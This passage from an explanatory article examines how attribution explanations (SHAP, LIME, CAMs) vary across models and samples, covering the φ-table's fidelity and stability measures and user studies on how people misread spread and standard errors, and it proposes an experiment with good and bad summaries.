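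Correlated genes may explain much of this. In a test with artificial data, Bensmail gave the models two copies of the same signal, and the first copy's share of the attribution ranged from 5% to 98% across groups of models. Each model may be perfectly consistent across its samples, so showing the spread for one model wouldn't reveal that the split between the copies was arbitrary.

Clustering didn't reliably separate real differences from chance. With LIME, the program found two groups of models in every division of the data, although the explanations changed gradually with the penalty. In a separate control with shuffled labels, it still found two groups on average. The control models were 90.6% accurate, below the 93.1% they would have reached by always choosing the more common class. Cosine similarity was more informative. It was above 0.5 for every pair of real explanations, compared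 with 51% and 67% of pairs in two shuffled controls.

### Patients or models

Bensmail also reconstructed a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation and trained it on 20 different samples of the patients. The average of the 20 explanations shared only 23 of its top 50 genes with the closest model's explanation. To find out why, Bensmail measured the overlap between lists of top genes as the number of genes two lists share divided by the number that appear in either.

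The overlap was 0.89 between lists from the same model but different groups of 40 patients, and only 0.11 between lists from different models but the same 40 patients. An analyst with just one of these models would get nearly the same list of genes from new patients and might trust it, although retraining the model would replace most of those genes. The high overlap doesn't mean that individual patients are alike, since each list is an average over 40 of them.

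In another experiment, deep networks that differed only in their random starting point usually gave similar explanations, but a few gave nearly opposite ones with almost the same accuracy. A network can add the same amount to the scores of both classes without changing its probabilities, which depend only on the difference between the scores, but this can completely change the attributions for a single score. CAMs could be affected too, since they explain a single class score. Subtracting the average map of all classes from each class's map would remove anything the network adds equally to every score.

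Bensmail, whose method is the subject of patent applications, recommends reporting the largest share of a summary's top features found in any single model. The same check would work for a class-level summary, with samples in place of models, but the median share would be more useful than the largest because in a class of 5,000 packets at least one is likely to resemble the average by chance.

### Importance without a direction

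The φ-table, which Kim and colleagues first posted in December 2025, separates several of these questions for models that predict a quantity. It ranks features by their mean absolute SHAP value, $I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_{ij}|$, and selects the highest-ranked ones. It then standardises all quantities and fits a linear model to the original model's predictions. The slope $\beta_j$ shows whether the prediction generally rises or falls with feature $j$.

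A short calculation shows why the squared feature in their earlier example has a slope of zero despite its importance. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, $X_1$ is distributed symmetrically, and the model is

$$f(X) = a(X_1^2 - 1) + cX_2.$$

The SHAP values of the two features are then $a(X_1^2 - 1)$ and $cX_2$. The slope of $X_1$ is proportional to $\mathrm{E}[X_1 f(X)] = a(\mathrm{E}[X_1^3] - \mathrm{E}[X_1]) + c\,\mathrm{E}[X_1X_2]$. The first term is zero by symmetry and the second by independence, so $X_1$ has no overall direction however large $a$ is.

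If both features are normally distributed, and $a = 3$ and $c = 1$, the mean absolute SHAP values are 2.9 for $X_1$ and 0.8 for $X_2$. In a beeswarm plot, both the high and low values of $X_1$ would lie on the right, with the values near zero on the left.

The table also reports how well the linear model matches the original. If $z_i$ is the original model's standardised prediction for sample $i$, $\hat{z}_i$ the linear model's and $\bar{z}$ the mean of the $z_i$, the fidelity is

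$$\mathrm{Fid} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}.$$

For stability, the program draws $B$ bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the same size drawn with replacement, and refits the linear model to each. If $\hat\beta$ is the original list of slopes and $\hat\beta^{(b)}$ the list from bootstrap sample $b$, then

$$D^{(b)} = \frac{\lVert \hat\beta^{(b)} - \hat\beta\rVert}{\lVert\hat\beta\rVert + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{BStab} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{1 + D^{(b)}},$$

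where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the slopes typically change by a tenth of their overall size, the stability is about 0.91.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee high stability. If the output is the sum of two nearly identical features, a linear model can match it perfectly, but small changes in the data can shift the slope from one feature to the other. Stability can also be high when fidelity is low. For a model of bicycle rentals, fidelity averaged only 0.40 but stability was 0.89, while a model of Californian house prices had a fidelity of 0.78 and a stability of 0.64.

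In one table for the house prices, average household occupancy had the second-highest SHAP importance. Its slope was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.07 and a stability of 0.15, so Kim and colleagues labelled its direction "ambiguous". The interval is easier to interpret than the stability score, because the stability formula divides by the size of the slope and so gives low scores to slopes near zero even if they are precise.

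The bootstrap changes only the samples being explained. The original model and the selected features stay fixed, so high stability doesn't mean that a retrained model would give the same table. So far, the method covers only tabular data and models that predict quantities, though the researchers suggest applying it to class scores.

### What a display should label separately

A single "±" beside an average could stand for any of five quantities, and each needs a different experiment.

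| Label | What the analyst varies | What stays fixed | Effect of adding samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between samples | the samples | model and method | measured more precisely, but no smaller |
| Uncertainty of the average | the set of samples | model and method | shrinks |
| Repeat noise | the random draws | sample, model and method | averages out, unless all samples share it |
| Disagreement between methods | the method | samples and model | none in general |
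| Variation between models | the training | samples and method | none in general |

In a glyph map, the size of each square should show only the spread between samples, with any independent repeat noise subtracted. The other quantities could appear in a label when the reader selects a cell. For the earlier example, with 100 samples explained once each and independent noise, the label could give 2.2 as the spread between samples, 2.0 as the repeat noise and 0.3 as the standard error of the average.

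Separate maps show disagreement between methods better than a standard deviation does, since the methods may use different units or measure different things. For variation between models, a second map could show how much each feature's class average changes after retraining. Fidelity needs its own label because it measures how well a summary matches the model, not how much anything varies.

Repeating every calculation can take a long time. One SHAP run on 9,000 borrowers took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. But an analyst can estimate the average noise from a sample of the class. Five runs on a random 100 of those borrowers would add only about 5% to the computing time.

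## What people conclude when spread is shown or hidden

Separate labels for spread and standard error help only if readers use them. Researchers have hardly studied whether they do in class-level summaries, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with charts of other data, such as average wages by group or the results of a treatment.

### Three network experts

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people read the glyph map correctly. In 2023, Cherepanov and colleagues still wanted to learn whether network experts understand the maps, whether the maps fit what the experts know, whether the experts can act on them and whether the tool is easy to use. They also planned controlled experiments on trust. The group's 2026 evaluation was qualitative and covered a whole dashboard. Cherepanov says evaluation in this field is challenging because network experts have little background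 in machine learning.

Cherepanov and colleagues did test their 2022 tool, which shows the CAM of a single packet, in interviews with three experts. The experts had 5 to 20 years of experience in network analysis, and two had also worked with machine learning for five years. After an introduction, they used the tool on real traffic without help. Each expert completed all three tasks, which involved finding packets by properties such as the predicted application, looking up details and picking out the most significant bytes in a CAM. They rated the tool 78 out of 100 on average on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire.

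The experts were sceptical of classifiers that give no explanation. They said the CAM builds trust because it lets them examine the details, but all three wanted to use the tool for longer before trusting it more. The researchers concluded that the tool raises trust, and in 2023 they called the results "overwhelmingly positive".

The interviews are good evidence that experts can learn to read a CAM quickly, but weak evidence about trust. There were only three participants, and they could find the reddest bytes without judging whether those bytes should be red. No task involved a faulty explanation, so an expert who believed every coloured map would also have solved all three tasks. A single packet also has no spread between samples, so the interviews can't show how people would read a class average.

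### From a group's average to its members

A reader who sees only an average may assume that it describes every member of the group. If a chart shows that one group earns less on average, for example, viewers may conclude that everyone in it earns less, and then that something about these people is the cause. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, tested whether showing the variation within each group makes viewers less likely to blame its members.

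In the first experiment, 329 crowdworkers saw the wages of restaurant staff in four groups. Of these, 177 saw a bar chart of only the averages, and the other 152 saw a jitter plot, which has a dot for every person, with a marker at each average. Participants then rated their agreement with ten explanations, none of which the charts supported, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five explanations were personal (e.g. Group A works harder than Group D), and five were external (e.g. Group A works in more expensive restaurants).

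People who saw the bar chart agreed with the personal explanations about 7 points more than people who saw the jitter plot. This is a fairly small effect, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.32. For external explanations, the difference was 3.7 points and not statistically significant. The direction for bar charts is wrong in the paper's abstract, but the detailed results are clear.

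Bars and dots differ in more than the spread they show, so the second experiment compared three charts that all used dots. One showed only the averages, another was a jitter plot, and the third added to each average a prediction interval, a line that covers about 95% of individual values. The 434 participants saw data on income, literacy or life expectancy. Agreement with personal explanations was 7.3 points lower with prediction intervals than with averages alone. With jitter plots it was 5.1 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

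This is encouraging for the glyph map, which also reduces each distribution to a centre and a spread. However, the jitter plots in the first experiment used normally distributed values, and those in the second experiment were similar. An interval describes such data well, but it would hide a split like B's. The charts also had only three or four groups, whereas a map of a packet has up to 1,500 cells.

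The results carry over most directly to classifiers of people. For example, an analyst who sees that missed payments have a high average attribution among rejected borrowers might assume that every rejected borrower missed payments. The effect could be weaker for classifiers of things like network packets, because people don't hold social stereotypes about them. Holder and Xiong also measured how much viewers agreed with proposed causes, not whether they thought the members of a group were alike. Their experiments therefore make it plausible that showing spread discourages overgeneralising from a class average, but they don't test it.

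### Mistaking the standard error for the spread

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, asked people directly about individual outcomes. Participants imagined a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farther across ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, while the opponent's standard boulder averages 100 metres. Both distances had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

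Some participants saw the averages with 95% confidence intervals, which extended only about 1 metre in each direction because each average came from 1,000 slides. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which extended about 30 metres. The analysis covered 1,743 people, after the researchers excluded those who didn't recognise that two standard boulders have equal chances.

People who saw confidence intervals estimated the special boulder's chance of winning at 86% on average, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals, which show the spread. They were willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder, while the prediction-interval group would pay 50. It was worth only 17.5 because it raised the chance of winning 250 by 7 percentage points. Showing the spread made people's estimates much more accurate, but they were still too high.

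A written explanation helped less than changing the chart. Even when the caption described both intervals, the offers were 72 Ice Dollars with one interval in the chart and 54 with the other. The exact numbers that appear when a reader hovers over a cell of the glyph map may likewise fail to correct an impression the squares have already given.

The second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, added two displays. One kept the confidence intervals but widened the axis to cover the range of individual slides. The other was an animation called a hypothetical outcome plot, in which each frame showed one random slide for each boulder. People offered 88 Ice Dollars when shown ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the widened axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation.

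Some participants saw a special boulder with an advantage of 16 metres instead of 4, which raises its chance of winning from 57% to 76%. The average estimate of this chance was 10 percentage points higher for the stronger boulder among people who saw prediction intervals or animations, but only 3 points higher among those who saw ordinary confidence intervals. Many people who saw confidence intervals had already given estimates close to 100% for the weaker boulder.

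Finally, the participants distributed 100 balls over 20 ranges of distance to show where they expected each boulder to land. Their averages were about right with all four displays, but those who had seen confidence intervals made the distributions too narrow. A reader of a class summary could likewise know the average attribution accurately but expect the samples to be far more alike than they are. The risk is greatest in large classes, which have the smallest standard errors.

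Holder and Xiong's third experiment had a similar but less clear result. Among 281 participants, those who saw confidence intervals agreed with personal explanations 5 points more than those who saw prediction intervals (p = 0.04). They also agreed slightly more with external explanations, and the experiment didn't show that the two effects differed. Wide intervals may simply make people more cautious about any explanation.

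Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* and found that even experts can confuse the precision of an estimate with the variability of individual outcomes. Network analysts may therefore also misread an unlabeled "±".

Prominent averages can also draw attention away from the spread. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) compared eight displays of uncertainty and found that adding averages to them slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. A reader of the glyph map might likewise compare the colours and neglect the sizes. An analyst can guard against this by looking at a map of the standard deviations before adding the averages.

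Animation could also work for class summaries. A program could show the CAMs of random packets at the 2.5 frames per second that Hofman and colleagues used, and 100 packets would take 40 seconds. Feature B would flip between red and blue, and C would turn red in about one frame in ten. Because each frame is a complete sample, viewers might also notice that two features always change together, which the glyph map can't show. With 1,500 bytes, however, they would need to know which ones to watch.

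### Uncertainty beside an attribution

In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) tested displays of uncertainty in explanations of a model. Participants played wine inspectors and used a system that predicted a quality score from 0 to 100 based on five chemical measurements. They had to estimate the score and accept the wine if they thought the score was above 50. Two of the measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint, were uncertain, so their attributions were uncertain too.

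The study compared five versions of the system. The first gave no explanation, and the second showed an attribution for each measurement. The third added the uncertainty of each attribution as a "±" number. The fourth suppressed uncertainty by refitting LIME with a penalty on uncertain measurements, which reduced their attributions and shifted some of the credit to the other measurements. The fifth showed these suppressed attributions with their remaining uncertainty.

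Wang and colleagues first drew the uncertainty as violin plots, but many lay participants in a pilot study struggled to learn to read them. That difficulty matters for class summaries because a violin plot is one of the few displays that show B's split clearly. In other pilot studies that screened people for their ability to read graphs, violin plots led to higher trust than plain attributions. Analysts may therefore need some training before violin plots are useful to them.

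The main analysis included 131 crowdworkers. Each used two versions of the system and judged 15 wines with each. The table compares three of the versions. Trust and confidence are ratings from −3 to 3, where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree".

| Measure | Attributions only | With "±" numbers | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per wine | 15.3 seconds | 18.3 seconds | no significant difference |
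| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 (not significant) | 13.9 |
| Trust in the system | 1.35 | no significant difference | 1.92 |
| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | no significant difference | 1.74 |

The "±" numbers made people about 20% slower without improving their decisions or their trust. The paper's introduction mentions an improvement in trust, but the main study didn't find one. Suppression increased trust and the number of correct decisions, but people's score estimates were not significantly closer to the true scores than with plain attributions.

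Interviews with 12 other people, recruited through a university mailing list, suggest why the extra numbers did not help. Some said they better understood where the uncertainty in the total score came from. Another became less certain of the score after seeing the "±" numbers, although the score's uncertainty had not changed.

One interviewee used the uncertainty to support what she already believed. She expected a low level of vinegar taint to raise the score, but the system gave it an attribution of −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1.0. She took this to mean that the true attribution could be positive, and she raised her estimate by 1. An analyst could misuse spread in the same way, by picking whichever value in a wide distribution fits a favoured theory.

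Reactions also depended on how well people tolerated uncertainty. When shown "±" numbers, those who tolerated it well gave scores that differed from the system's by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the others. This analysis was exploratory and relied on a short questionnaire, but it suggests that the same display can reassure some readers and worry others.

The uncertainty in the wine study came from imprecise measurements, not from differences between samples. A "±" beside alcohol meant that the attribution for that wine might have been different with an exact measurement. The benefits of suppression in this study therefore don't justify using it for spread between samples, where it would hide features like B, as value-suppressing palettes do.

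### Higher trust and well-placed trust

The gain in correct decisions is also weak evidence that people trusted the system for good reasons. Wang and colleagues selected only wines that the system had predicted to be on the correct side of 50, so every decision to overrule it was wrong. People overruled the system about 2.4 times in 15 wines with plain attributions and 1.1 times with suppressed ones. Suppression thus made people more willing to follow a system that was always right.

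Trust in a system is well placed if people rely on it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The accuracy of their decisions may not be enough to measure this, even if the system makes some mistakes. Suppose the system were wrong about 3 of the 15 wines, and people overruled it at random, as often as they did in the study. They would make 10.6 correct decisions on average with plain attributions and 11.3 with suppressed ones. Suppression would still look better, even though people could not tell correct predictions from wrong ones in either case.

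Wang and colleagues left the study of well-placed trust to future work because people need feedback over many trials, or strong knowledge of the subject, to learn when a system is wrong. They expect that showing suppressed attributions would also lead people to trust wrong predictions. This is a concern partly because a model can still rely heavily on a measurement whose attribution has been suppressed. In one interview, suppression changed the attribution of alcohol from −6.1 to −0.1 without changing the prediction model.

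The interviews with network experts have a similar limitation. The experts said that explanations build trust, but they had no faulty explanations to reject. Their answers may also have been polite, since they were speaking to the people who had built the tool. A better test would make people act on their trust and include summaries they should not trust.

### An experiment with good and bad summaries

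In such an experiment, the researchers would construct the attributions themselves, so they would know which summaries describe their classes well. They could count a summary as good if, for each highlighted byte, at least 80% of the samples have attributions within 1 unit of the average.

Each good summary would have a bad counterpart with the same averages. For example, a byte with an average attribution of 3 could have 3 in all 100 samples of the good version, but +9 in half of the samples and −3 in the other half of the bad version. People who see only the averages can't distinguish the two versions, so any improvement with another display must come from the information it adds.

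Participants would accept or reject each summary after practising with feedback. Accepting a good summary would earn them a point and accepting a bad one would cost a point, while rejecting would have no effect. Let $h$ be the share of good summaries that people accept and $f$ the share of bad ones. If there are equally many of both, the average score per summary is

$$\frac{h - f}{2}.$$

The score rises only if people distinguish good summaries from bad ones. The overall acceptance rate, $(h+f)/2$, measures how trusting they are in general. The following made-up results show why the researchers would need both numbers.

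| Display | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Overall acceptance | Points per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Display P | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Display Q | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Display R | 85% | 35% | 60% | 0.25 |

P makes people trust all the summaries more and Q makes them trust all of them less, but neither helps people tell the summaries apart. R lowers overall trust and is the only display that improves people's judgement. P would probably score best on a questionnaire that asked only how much people trust the summaries.

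The experiment could compare averages alone with five other displays: averages with standard errors, the glyph map with large squares for high spread, the same map with the scale reversed, the map with a drill-down, and a sham map with random square sizes. If people accept more summaries with the sham map than with averages alone, its detailed appearance is enough to raise trust. Comparing the two size scales would also show whether large squares lead people to notice B.

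In the 2023 usage scenario, familiar results raised the analyst's trust, and they could distort people's judgement. Half of the good summaries and half of the bad ones should highlight expected bytes, and the rest surprising ones, to separate the effect of familiarity from that of quality. If people accept bad summaries that highlight port numbers more often than good summaries that highlight unfamiliar bytes, they are relying on their expectations more than on the spread.

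The experiment should also include attributions that are consistent but wrong. The researchers could write a simple classifier that reads only the protocol number, then move its attributions to the port numbers in every sample. The summary would have little spread and look plausible, but it would highlight bytes that the classifier never uses. Participants would be asked separately whether the classifier relies on the highlighted bytes. If seeing the spread makes them more likely to say yes, they are mistaking consistency for fidelity.

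A rough calculation gives the number of participants needed. Suppose each person judges ten good and ten bad summaries with one display, and accepts about 70% of them. Chance then contributes a variance of $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 / 10 = 0.042$ to a person's value of $h-f$. If people's true values also differ with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total variance is 0.082. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 between two displays at the 5% level, the researchers need about

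$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.082}{0.15^2} \approx 57$$

people per display, or about 340 for all six. Comparing every pair of displays would require more, because of the correction for multiple tests.

Recruiting that many network experts would be hard, so the researchers could run the full experiment with students who have taken a networks course, then test the two or three most promising displays with a smaller group of experts. If each expert used all of these displays, in random order and with different summaries, differences between people would matter less. The researchers should also record how long each decision takes, because an extra three seconds per judgement, as in the wine study, would add 75 minutes to a review of 1,500 cells.
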